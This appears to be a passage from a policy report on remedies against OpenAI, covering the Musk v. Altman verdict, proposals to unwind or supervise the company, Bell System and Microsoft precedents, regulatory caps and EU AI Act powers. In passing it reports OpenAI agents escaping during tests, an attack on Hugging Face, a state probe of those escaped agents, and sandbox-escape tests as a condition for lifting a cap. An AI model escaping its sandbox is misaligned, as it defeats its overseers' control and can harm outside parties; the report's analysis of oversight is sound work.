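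In a response filed three days later, OpenAI (2026) argued that Musk had no standing to seek these orders, had requested them far too late, and was challenging a deal that two attorneys general had approved.

OpenAI's argument that Musk lacked standing was strongest against his request to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. Under the California statute that OpenAI cited, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director, and Musk was none of these. He cited two cases in which courts removed a charity's directors, but California's attorney general had brought both. The statute does not cover officers of a for-profit subsidiary, so his request to remove Altman and Brockman from the company was less clearly barred. For that request, Musk could rely on a broader law that lets a person with standing "enjoin, correct" or "otherwise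 remedy" a breach of a charitable trust.

OpenAI also argued that returning money to the nonprofit would be a derivative remedy, meaning one that belongs to the organization rather than the person suing. The judge, who had dismissed Musk's derivative claims in 2025, seems to have accepted at least part of this argument. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, she told Musk's lawyers during the trial that they must either drop the case or proceed on the basis that any damages would go to him.

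The complaint about late notice was serious for a request of this size. At a hearing in March, Musk's lawyer had confirmed that Musk sought the same monetary remedy on all four claims then remaining. His damages expert had calculated only what the nonprofit had gained. His expert on nonprofits had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 transaction that Musk now wanted to reverse. Nobody had gathered evidence about what unwinding would cost investors, employees or suppliers, and OpenAI said many of them had made plans around the completed deal.

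The attorneys general's approval, which came with conditions, was relevant but could not settle the matter. They had spent more than a year reviewing the proposals and had a legal duty to protect the charity's assets. Musk had also told the court in 2024 that it should block the conversion "absent such approval". But approving a transaction does not establish that everything leading up to it was lawful. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), which Musk cited, the Supreme Court held that California could ask for the break-up of a supermarket merger that the FTC had already cleared.

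Musk's other precedents also came from merger cases. In one, a federal appeals court upheld an order undoing a merger of door manufacturers even though the plaintiff had sued four years after the deal closed, so delay alone does not make unwinding impossible. But a judge can usually undo a merger by ordering the sale of one of the two businesses it joined. OpenAI's conversion changed the rights of investors in a single business, so a judge would have had no comparable sale to order.

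Judges are cautious about structural remedies even when the plaintiff has won. In 2001 an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two, partly because the trial judge had not held a proper hearing on the remedy. In September 2025 a judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had found that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

### The verdict and what it left undecided

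Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into liability and remedies phases, Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported. Nine jurors would advise her on liability, and she would decide the remedies alone. According to AI Law Wiki, Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial opened on April 27, leaving the claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment and the claim against Microsoft.

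On May 18 the jury found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had brought his claims too late. According to The American Bazaar, he could not recover for harm before August 5, 2021 on the first count, August 5, 2022 on the second, or November 14, 2021 on the third. Those dates fall two or three years before he sued the defendants concerned. Musk testified that he realized what was happening only in late 2022, when he learned of a $10 billion Microsoft investment, but the jury did not believe he had been unaware for so long.

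The verdict was not binding, but the judge adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims from the bench. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so they did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

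Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge was already holding a hearing on remedies while the jury deliberated, and that the verdict interrupted it. She then had no reason to continue. There is no public record of a ruling on whether Musk could add the structural requests so late, whether he had standing to make them, or whether they would do more good than harm.

Even a full hearing might not have answered the last question as it concerns AI. During the trial, the judge repeatedly limited evidence about AI safety and would not let an expert witness use the word "extinction". In her view, the case was about a donor's gift, not about whether AI threatens humanity. If she had found a breach of trust, she would have chosen a remedy mainly to repair that breach, regardless of how the remedy affected the pace of research.

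Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask permission to appeal while the rest of the lawsuit was still pending, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said that such rulings can rarely be appealed because the rule is usually clear. No decision on an appeal had been reported by late November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a November 26 article about a separate antitrust trial due in March 2027, mentions only the loss in May.

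Even if Musk won his appeal, he would still have to win on liability, at a new trial or before the judge, and then persuade her to grant the remedies that would restructure OpenAI. By then the 2025 deal would be several years old.

The time limit can make it hard to challenge a developer's structure, because it can start running at the first step away from a charitable mission, when there may be little money at stake and no obvious harm. Governments have longer to sue. California's attorney general, for example, has ten years to bring a charitable-trust claim, so the state could sue over conduct that is too old for a donor to challenge. Suing would be awkward, though, if the state had already approved the resulting structure.

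### How unwinding would affect research and release

Musk's request left open how far back the court should go. Undoing only the 2025 deal would restore a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns. OpenAI built GPT-4 and ChatGPT under that structure. Restoring the original charity, with no for-profit subsidiary, would be a much greater change. Musk wanted OpenAI to operate "as the nonprofit it was intended to be", which suggests he wanted the original charity back. But at trial his lawyer said Musk had never objected to a subsidiary that supported the nonprofit.

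| | Undo only the 2025 deal | Restore a nonprofit with no for-profit subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Hold rights to a limited share of profits | Lose their ownership and seek repayment |
| Employees | Hold profit-sharing units instead of shares | Have salaries and perhaps bonuses |
| Money for chips | Revenue, loans and private investment on worse terms | Revenue, loans and donations |
| Microsoft | Could return to something like its earlier contract | Would need a new contract |
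| Probable effect on research pace | A delay of months | A much longer delay, with many staff leaving |

The best evidence of how much OpenAI's structure matters to investors comes from a deal made before its conversion. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors were therefore willing to back the old structure, but with half as much money.

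OpenAI argued at trial that building advanced AI takes more capital than a traditional nonprofit can raise, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Molo pointed out while cross-examining Altman that Stanford had recently raised more than $3 billion in donations in one year. At that rate, OpenAI could have matched Microsoft's $13 billion in a little over four years, which is about how long Microsoft took to invest it. Matching SoftBank's $40 billion would take more than thirteen years. Molo's comparison is reasonable for OpenAI's early years but not for the present, and few charities can raise as much as Stanford.

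Most of the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI's lawyers put at roughly $200 billion, are its stake in the for-profit company. If a court abolished the company's shares, the nonprofit could not sell them to fund research or buy chips. It could still charge for ChatGPT, because nonprofits can sell services, but it could not raise money through a public share offering, which OpenAI was considering at the time of the trial.

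By Ho and colleagues' figures, a developer that went a year without adding computing power would lose five or six months of progress, assuming its researchers stayed and worked as before. OpenAI's delay would be shorter if chips it had already paid for kept arriving.

Researchers might leave OpenAI if a court unwound its structure, because many of them have a large part of their wealth in the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million. Musk's notice asked Altman and Brockman, but not ordinary employees, to give up their equity, but unwinding would still turn employees' shares into something else. A court could soften this by letting staff keep what they had earned so far, though it could not stop them from joining a rival, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

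**Partner contracts.** OpenAI depends on other companies for computing power. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which kept rights to OpenAI's models through 2032. An unwinding order would have to specify which of these commitments remained in force. If OpenAI still owed the money but could no longer sell shares, it might have to cut research to pay for the cloud services. If Microsoft kept its rights to existing models, it could keep selling them while OpenAI reorganized.

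OpenAI announced its first conversion plan in December 2024 and completed a revised one ten months later, with the support of its board, its main investors and eventually two attorneys general. An unwilling company with angry investors would take longer, and the order might not take effect until appeals had ended. Researchers could continue to train models during that time, although executives would be more distracted and recruits might prefer an employer with a more certain future.

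### Would a nonprofit slow down?

In early 2025 OpenAI said that Musk's requested injunction would "debilitate" its business, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government called the later requests an existential threat. People who favor unwinding OpenAI's structure hope for a board that answers to a charitable mission and can hold back a dangerous model without worrying about shareholders.

The fear that a court order would cripple OpenAI is exaggerated if the court undid only the 2025 deal, because OpenAI was a leading developer for years while it capped investors' returns. The fear is much more plausible if OpenAI had to give up outside ownership altogether, because it would then compete for chips against rivals that could still sell shares.

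OpenAI's founding documents give only limited support for the hoped-for restraint. The certificate of incorporation describes the nonprofit's specific purpose as funding "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, so directors who followed it faithfully would still be developing AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, but the condition is narrow and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had been met.

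OpenAI was not especially cautious in its nonprofit years either. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Altman that OpenAI had to hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI laboratory. Achiam testified that Musk, when he left in 2018, wanted to race towards artificial general intelligence because he feared that someone else would misuse it.

The existing structure has a weakness, however. The Mendocino Voice points out that in May 2026 the boards of the nonprofit and the for-profit company were identical except for one person, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Molo told the jury that the foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants. A nonprofit like that could veto a release but would have few staff to advise it on when to do so.

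A court could address this without unwinding OpenAI's structure by requiring separate boards and a technical staff for the nonprofit, though nobody asked the court for an order in those terms. Such an order would cost investors little and leave OpenAI able to buy chips. It would slow the company only when the independent directors saw a reason to, which is closer to what supporters of a nonprofit say they want.

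OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 suggests that it can also restrain itself under its current structure, although the threat of legal action may have contributed. The pause does not show whether the company would accept one that lasted several years and threatened its survival.

### Removing the leaders

OpenAI's own board dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Brockman resigned the same day. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow them to Microsoft, which had offered to hire everyone. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

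The episode is the best available evidence about removal. The nonprofit had full legal authority over the company but could not enforce its decision to remove Altman, because the staff and the main investor took his side. That supports Musk's view that money had come to outweigh the charity, but it also suggests that OpenAI could lose much of its research staff if a court removed Altman.

A judge would be harder to pressure than a board. Altman and Brockman could not return while the order stood, and anyone who let them run the company informally would risk contempt. Employees might also react differently to a finding of misconduct after a trial than they did to an abrupt dismissal that the board barely explained. But the board would still choose the next chief executive, who could be more cautious or could be eager to prove that OpenAI was still in the lead.

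Leaders removed from one company can also start another. Several senior OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and it released a competing chatbot about two years later. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, left in 2024 and raised $1 billion for his own company within a few months. If Altman were removed and did the same, OpenAI's research might slow down without slowing the industry's.

The disruption from removing the two men would therefore probably delay research by weeks or months, or longer if many employees left with them. The lasting effect would depend almost entirely on their successors. Removing them is easier to defend as a response to dishonesty, if a court found any, than as a way to control the pace of AI.

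### What happened after the Bell System remedies

Critics of structural remedies often argue that they damage innovation. Economists have tested this claim by studying the Bell System, the US telephone monopoly that AT&T ran for most of the twentieth century. AT&T owned local telephone companies, a long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and a research laboratory, Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor. The US government sued AT&T twice, with different results.

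The first case began in 1949, when the Justice Department asked a court to separate Western Electric from AT&T. It ended in 1956 with a consent decree that left the company whole and relied mainly on compulsory licensing. AT&T had to license all its existing patents, almost always without royalties, and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) studied the decree's effects in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. For each of the 7,820 patents the decree covered, they looked for other companies' patents of the same age, in the same technical field, that inventors had cited about as often before the case. They compared how often later inventors cited the two groups. If licensing helped people build on Bell's work, citations to Bell's patents should have risen relative to the others after 1956.

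They did rise, and the effect lasted. A 2017 version of the study put the increase at about 17% in the first five years, mostly from young and small companies. The design is persuasive because the decree covered every existing patent, so officials could not have chosen patents that were about to become important anyway.

But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications. The researchers found no effect within the industry, where Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric and rivals had few other customers. They concluded that free patents were not enough when a company could still shut its competitors out of the market.

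The second case dealt with that problem directly. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the company settled in 1982. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. It kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting in telecommunications before and after the break-up with trends in other technologies. It estimated that US inventors' telecommunications patents rose by 19%, and that companies outside the Bell System accounted for the growth. Inventors also worked on a wider range of ideas.

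The second estimate is less certain than the first. Digital switching, fiber optics and mobile phones were also changing telecommunications in the 1980s, and a comparison with other industries cannot fully separate their effects from those of the break-up. Patents are also a poor measure of basic research. Bell Labs had relied on steady funding from a monopoly, and its fundamental research shrank in the decades after the break-up.

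Even so, the two studies are strong evidence against the general claim that structural or licensing remedies reduce innovation. They measure innovation across an industry, though, and the gains came from companies other than the one under the order. A remedy that weakened OpenAI's position could therefore speed up its competitors, which is discouraging for someone who wants AI to advance more slowly.

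Several features of the Bell cases would not carry over to OpenAI:

- AT&T's rivals had trouble reaching customers until the break-up. OpenAI already has several strong competitors, so restructuring it would open up much less of the market.
- Bell's knowledge was in patents that anyone could read and, after 1956, use. A frontier developer keeps much of its knowledge secret, in model parameters, datasets and training methods.
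- The 1984 break-up preserved the owners' investment. AT&T's shareholders received shares in each of the regional companies. Unwinding OpenAI into a charity would take ownership away.
- AT&T paid for research from telephone bills that customers had to pay every month. OpenAI needs outside investors to buy chips years before it knows what they will earn.

The difference in funding matters most for pace. After 1984, AT&T still had a profitable long-distance business to support Bell Labs. A court copying the break-up could separate OpenAI's research laboratory from ChatGPT and give investors shares in both. That would protect their ownership, but the laboratory would lose its main source of revenue and depend even more on outside capital. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) raises the question of whether frontier companies will become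 independent or remain tied to today's technology giants. A laboratory with no product would probably have to sell itself to one of those giants, which might well have the money to speed up its work.

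## Continuing supervision by courts, monitors and attorneys general

A court can supervise a developer for years without replacing its owners or leaders. How much this slows the developer depends mainly on whether the supervisor checks compliance afterwards or must approve each step in advance. Both take up staff time, but advance approval can also make the company wait.

### How supervision works

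Supervision begins with an order or settlement that sets out the company's duties. It can then go through several stages, only some of which require the company to wait for an answer.

| Stage | What happens | Does the developer have to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge states the duties and how long they last | Only if the order requires permission before acting |
| Reports | The developer reports to the court or the plaintiff at fixed intervals | Only if it must give notice before a particular step |
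| Monitor or technical committee | Outsiders inspect records, interview staff and test products | Only if the order lets them review a product before release |
| Disputes | The two sides negotiate, then ask the judge what the order means | Not formally, but going ahead risks contempt |
| Contempt | The plaintiff proves a breach, and the judge can impose fines until the developer complies | Only if the judge also halts the disputed conduct |
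| Modification | One side asks for new terms because circumstances have changed | Yes, because the old terms apply until the judge changes them |
| Expiry | The order ends on a set date or when the developer meets its conditions | Yes, if someone must first confirm that it has met them |

A dispute over whether a company has broken an order can last longer than a product cycle. A 1995 consent decree barred Microsoft from requiring computer makers to take other software in order to get Windows 95, but let it sell "integrated" products. In October 1997 the US Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking the decree by requiring computer makers to take its web browser, and asked for fines of $1 million a day. The judge declined to hold Microsoft in contempt because the decree's wording was ambiguous, but he issued a preliminary injunction and appointed a law professor to help resolve the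 dispute. In June 1998 an appeals court threw out both the injunction and the appointment, and two days later Microsoft released Windows 98 with the browser built in.

A contempt finding can take even longer. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over *Musk v. Altman*, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other payment methods. Appeals delayed the order until January 2024. Apple then charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases, and in April 2025 the judge found it in contempt.

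In both cases the company kept selling its products during the legal dispute. After the 1984 break-up of AT&T, by contrast, the regional telephone companies needed a waiver from the court to enter most new businesses. The Justice Department reviewed each request before the judge did, and by the early 1990s an answer could take years. The companies could not offer voice mail until 1988. Congress ended the waiver system in 1996.

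### Musk's request to supervise releases and financing

Musk wanted the court to restructure OpenAI and to supervise it after judgment. His April 2026 notice asked for a permanent injunction requiring the nonprofit and any for-profit subsidiary to honor OpenAI's founding commitments to safety-first development, open research and the broad benefit of humanity. The injunction would have placed any future product release, capital raise or corporate transaction that "implicates those commitments" under the court's continuing jurisdiction and its power to punish contempt. The judge dismissed his claims the next month, with no known ruling on this request.

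Musk did not specify whether OpenAI would need permission in advance. If OpenAI did not need it, the company could release a model and defend the decision later. Its lawyers might still advise it to ask first, because the commitments are vague and contempt of court is serious.

The limit to matters that "implicate" the commitments would exclude very little. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its leading models secret, so Musk could argue that almost every release breaks the promise of open research. That promise also conflicts with the promise of safety, since publishing a model that is good at hacking would help hackers, and a judge would have to decide which commitment takes priority.

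OpenAI replied that the court would have to police business decisions as they arose, "without endpoint or any workable limiting principle", and called this "not remotely administrable". It also argued that the injunction would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who still supervised the nonprofit.

A judge can easily fix the lack of an endpoint by putting an expiry date in the order. The lack of a workable limit is a much stronger objection. A judge can determine whether a company has opened its software to rivals, as Microsoft had to, but would have almost no basis for approving one model and rejecting another under a standard like "the broad benefit of humanity". Musk's wording is probably also too vague to satisfy the federal rule on how specifically injunctions must describe what they forbid.

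Musk's precedent for an overseer was much narrower. He cited an article about the J. Paul Getty Trust, a California arts charity whose chief executive had misused its money. In 2006 the state's attorney general appointed a monitor there for two years. The monitor's role was mainly to check that the trust had reformed its finances and governance, and did not include deciding which paintings it could buy.

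The argument about displacing the attorneys general is weaker than it was in April. In November the California Attorney General accused OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation of its escaped agents. Delaware had subpoenaed OpenAI by then too (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). If California's allegation is true, the officials OpenAI named as its proper supervisors were not getting what they needed to supervise it. That would be a reason to give those officials stronger powers, but not necessarily a reason to give powers to a former donor.

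### What advance review would do to a release schedule

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, less than four weeks before it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If a developer finished a new model every four weeks and released each one immediately, the newest model available to customers would be between zero and four weeks old, or two weeks on average.

The effect of a review depends on whether the reviewer can work on several models at once. If so, every model comes out later, but the developer releases just as many. If the reviewer takes one at a time and needs 12 weeks for each, a developer that finishes a model every four weeks would sensibly submit its newest model each time and never release the two in between.

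| Review time | Average age of the newest public model if reviews overlap | Average age if the reviewer takes one model at a time | Releases a year if the reviewer takes one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 13 |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 13 |
| 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 13 |
| 12 weeks | 14 weeks | 18 weeks | 4 |

At the earlier estimate of 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, a one-week review would leave the public model about half a point behind where it would otherwise be. A four-week review would leave it about two points behind, and a 12-week review would leave it nearly seven points behind if reviews overlapped and about nine if they did not.

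A review adds less delay if it runs alongside testing that the developer would do anyway. OpenAI itself slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety tests after determining that the model might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability under OpenAI's safety rules, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A four-week outside review during those tests might have added no delay. But a judge with hundreds of other cases would struggle to rule on a frontier model in four weeks, especially if the parties called rival experts, so 12 weeks is more realistic for a contested release.

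While a court reviews a release, the developer could keep using the unreleased model for research. Reviewing fundraising and contracts could slow research more, because they affect how many chips the developer gets. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras while Altman, Brockman and another director personally held shares in Cerebras. A court protecting a charity would have good reason to examine such a deal, and its review could delay the chips by months.

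A judge could reduce the delay by reviewing only models that were much more capable than their predecessors and letting a release go ahead unless the plaintiff objected within a week. Security fixes would need an exemption, as they would under a freeze.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI already has supervisors under the agreements that let it restructure in October 2025. The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring and got a list of commitments in return. The main document is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires the nonprofit to give the state at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

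- a change of control of the for-profit company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially weakens its special shares in some other way;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The list does not include releasing a model, or raising money unless that would also involve one of the listed changes. The wait can easily exceed 21 days, because the period does not start until the notice contains all the material facts. The state can hire experts to review the notice at the nonprofit's expense. It has no express veto, so if it objects, it has to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

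Other duties require OpenAI to stay in contact with the state but don't make the company wait before acting. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its mission at least annually. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

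Under the agreements, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California also required a contract that in effect gives the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

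These powers might not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. The agreement expressly mentions halting releases, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have demanded better-isolated tests if it had known about the problem in time. After the attack, OpenAI said it would take its findings to the committee once it finished its own review.

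There is some evidence that the committee has delayed releases. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not say in November 2025 whether it had ever stopped one. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review.

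The public account of his testimony doesn't identify the models, give the length of the delays, or specify whether the requests came before or after the 2025 agreements. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, and Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. The states only made those powers harder to remove, so they can't take full credit for the two delays. No public evidence links the committee or either state to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

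Critics doubt that the committee can do its job. It had four members in late 2025, all part-time directors. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the nonprofit's board, and only Kolter and Paul Christiano are not also on the for-profit company's board. Christiano joined on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing another such director. Campaigners who opposed the arrangement wrote the report card, but the overlap is a matter of record. A committee without its own technical staff would also have to rely heavily on what the company told it.

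The California agreement is slower to enforce than a court order. The San Francisco Superior Court can hear disputes about the agreement, but a breach is not contempt. A judge could punish OpenAI for contempt only if the state sued and won an order, and OpenAI then disobeyed it. When California did sue in November, it relied on other laws rather than the agreement.

OpenAI's agreement with California has no expiry date and ends only if both sides consent in writing. Six months after accepting this open-ended supervision, OpenAI objected to the supervision Musk requested. The two are not really comparable, because California's agreement lists what OpenAI must report, while Musk's request could have covered almost anything the company did.

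### Microsoft's technical committee

The best-documented example of long supervision in the software industry is the antitrust judgment against Microsoft of November 12, 2002. It was meant to last five years. Microsoft had to give computer makers more freedom to promote rival programs. It also had to license the protocols (communication rules) that Windows used to exchange data with Microsoft's servers.

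A technical committee of three software experts checked compliance. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee had its own staff and could read Microsoft's source code and interview its employees, all at Microsoft's expense. But the plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court or call its members as witnesses. This probably made engineers more willing to talk, and it meant the plaintiffs needed other evidence to prove a violation. The 2025 judgment against Google over internet search also set up a technical committee.

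Microsoft's main failure was in documenting the protocols. The committee kept finding errors and gaps, and in 2006 the company agreed to start much of the work again. By 2008 it told the judge that more than 600 employees and contractors were working on the documentation. That was less than 1% of its workforce, but many were engineers who knew Windows in detail and could otherwise have been improving it.

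The judge extended the protocol rules, and later most of the other terms, to November 2009 and then to May 12, 2011. Supervision of Microsoft lasted eight and a half years instead of five because the company had not done some of its work properly, so a company under a similar order has some control over when it ends.

It is hard to show that supervision delayed Microsoft's products. Windows Vista came out more than five years after Windows XP, but Microsoft had restarted the project in 2004 after its early code became unmanageable, and had diverted engineers to fix security flaws in XP. The big documentation effort began when Vista was nearly finished. After Google complained that Vista favored Microsoft's desktop search, Microsoft agreed in June 2007 to change this in an update. Vista had already been on sale for months by then, and sales continued.

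Bill Gates described much greater harm to Microsoft. He said in 2019 that without the antitrust case, people would be using Windows phones instead of Android. He attributed this to the distraction of the whole case, including a trial that ended years before the first iPhone, and he had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for the failure of Windows phones. Others argue that supervision made Microsoft hesitate to use Windows against young companies such as Google, but neither claim is easy to test.

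An AI developer would lose more from the same diversion of staff. Windows versions were years apart, so losing an engineer for a few months mattered less than it would to a company that planned to release its next model within four weeks of the last. Much would depend on the task, since writing down how agents are isolated might improve the next test environment, but documenting old models for lawyers would not.

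### Caps that last until controls improve

Two US regulators have limited how much a company could grow or produce until it fixed its internal controls. Neither required approval of each new product.

On February 2, 2018, the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. To remove the cap, the bank had to write plans for better governance and risk management, get the Fed to approve them, carry them out and pass an outside review.

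That review was originally due by the end of September 2018. The Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, seven years and four months after imposing it. In the meantime, Wells Fargo turned away some large deposits while JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion. Wells Fargo could still make loans and launch products as long as its total assets stayed under the limit.

The Fed could also change the cap quickly. In April 2020, Wells Fargo said the cap left it little room to make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Within days, the Fed stopped counting those loans towards the cap.

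On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to reinstall its bolts. On January 24 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it would not let Boeing increase production of the aircraft, which in practice capped output at 38 a month. Boeing had to produce a plan for improving quality, and the two agreed on metrics such as how much work the factory did out of sequence.

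The ceiling directly limited Boeing's output for about five of the first 21 months it was in force. Quality problems, parts shortages and a seven-week strike held deliveries of the 737 family to 265 in 2024, or about 22 a month. Production first reached the ceiling of 38 a month in May 2025, and the FAA raised the limit to 42 that October. The ceiling may also have discouraged managers from trying to speed up sooner.

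### A similar cap for AI

Some proposals already call for limits on AI developers that last until their controls improve. In early August 2026, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking by complex routes "unless and until" it showed it could run them in a controlled and responsible way, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The request was much narrower than a freeze on development. It came in a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent on the group's behalf, so OpenAI could refuse without risking contempt. Florida's proposed condition that a third party approve OpenAI's guardrails is similar but would apply to the development of new models generally.

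OpenAI has applied such a condition to itself. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many other research workloads that could not resume until they met a tougher security standard (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Unlike Wells Fargo, which had to satisfy the Fed, OpenAI decided for itself when its work met the standard.

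No plaintiff suing OpenAI is known to have asked for a cap on its total computing power or number of releases, so the bank and aircraft precedents are only analogies for such a cap.

A judge could follow the Wells Fargo example and cap the computing power that a developer uses for training and research at its current level, which would avoid having to define "more capable". The cap would end once outside testers had repeatedly failed to get agents out of the developer's sandboxes and staff had detected staged escapes within, say, an hour. The developer could choose which research to do within the cap, and the monitor could check the developer's figures against its cloud bills.

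A cap at the current level would work by giving executives a strong reason to fix their controls quickly. It would not prevent another attack like July's, because OpenAI already had enough computing power for that one. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a cap that lasted as long as Wells Fargo's would set a developer back by years, so the judge would need to set a date for reconsidering it.

A cap on releases, following the Boeing example, would be simpler to check but less useful. Boeing's 737s are much alike, but AI releases can differ in how much they improve on the last, so a developer limited to two a quarter could put more improvements into each.

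Either cap would need a capable supervisor. The Fed and the FAA have permanent staff who already inspected these companies, and the legal authority to withhold permission to expand. A judge would have to acquire that expertise through a monitor, after a plaintiff had proved a violation or the developer had agreed to a consent decree. A developer might well accept a cap if the alternative were a complete halt, since it could keep its researchers working and would know what it had to fix.

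## Regulators' powers to block, restrict or recall a model

The Federal Reserve and the FAA could limit Wells Fargo and Boeing without suing them, because Congress had already given the agencies that authority. Few regulators have similar authority over AI models. The main exception is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which since August 2026 has been able to make a developer withdraw a model from the European market. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict two models, but it used export controls, which are meant to prevent foreign access to sensitive technology. California and Congress are now considering powers designed for dangerous models.

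### The EU's powers step by step

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

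| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and answers | To check compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to test it, with access that can extend to source code | The answers are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Mitigation | 93 | Require the developer to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
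| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer has broken its duties, given misleading answers, refused access or ignored a measure |

Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while a recall also takes it away from people who already have it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could do both by switching off access from Europe. If customers have downloaded the model, a recall depends on their cooperation.

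The European Commission does not have to use these powers in order. It can fine a developer for a misleading answer to its first request, and Article 93 does not require it to try mitigation before a recall. However, EU measures must be proportionate, so the Commission would need a good reason to skip mitigation. In guidance for developers, it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback.

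The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it orders measures under Article 93. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The result is much like a US consent decree, except that no judge is involved. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behavior without any finding that they broke the law.

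The duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines only on August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but few of today's leading models are that old.

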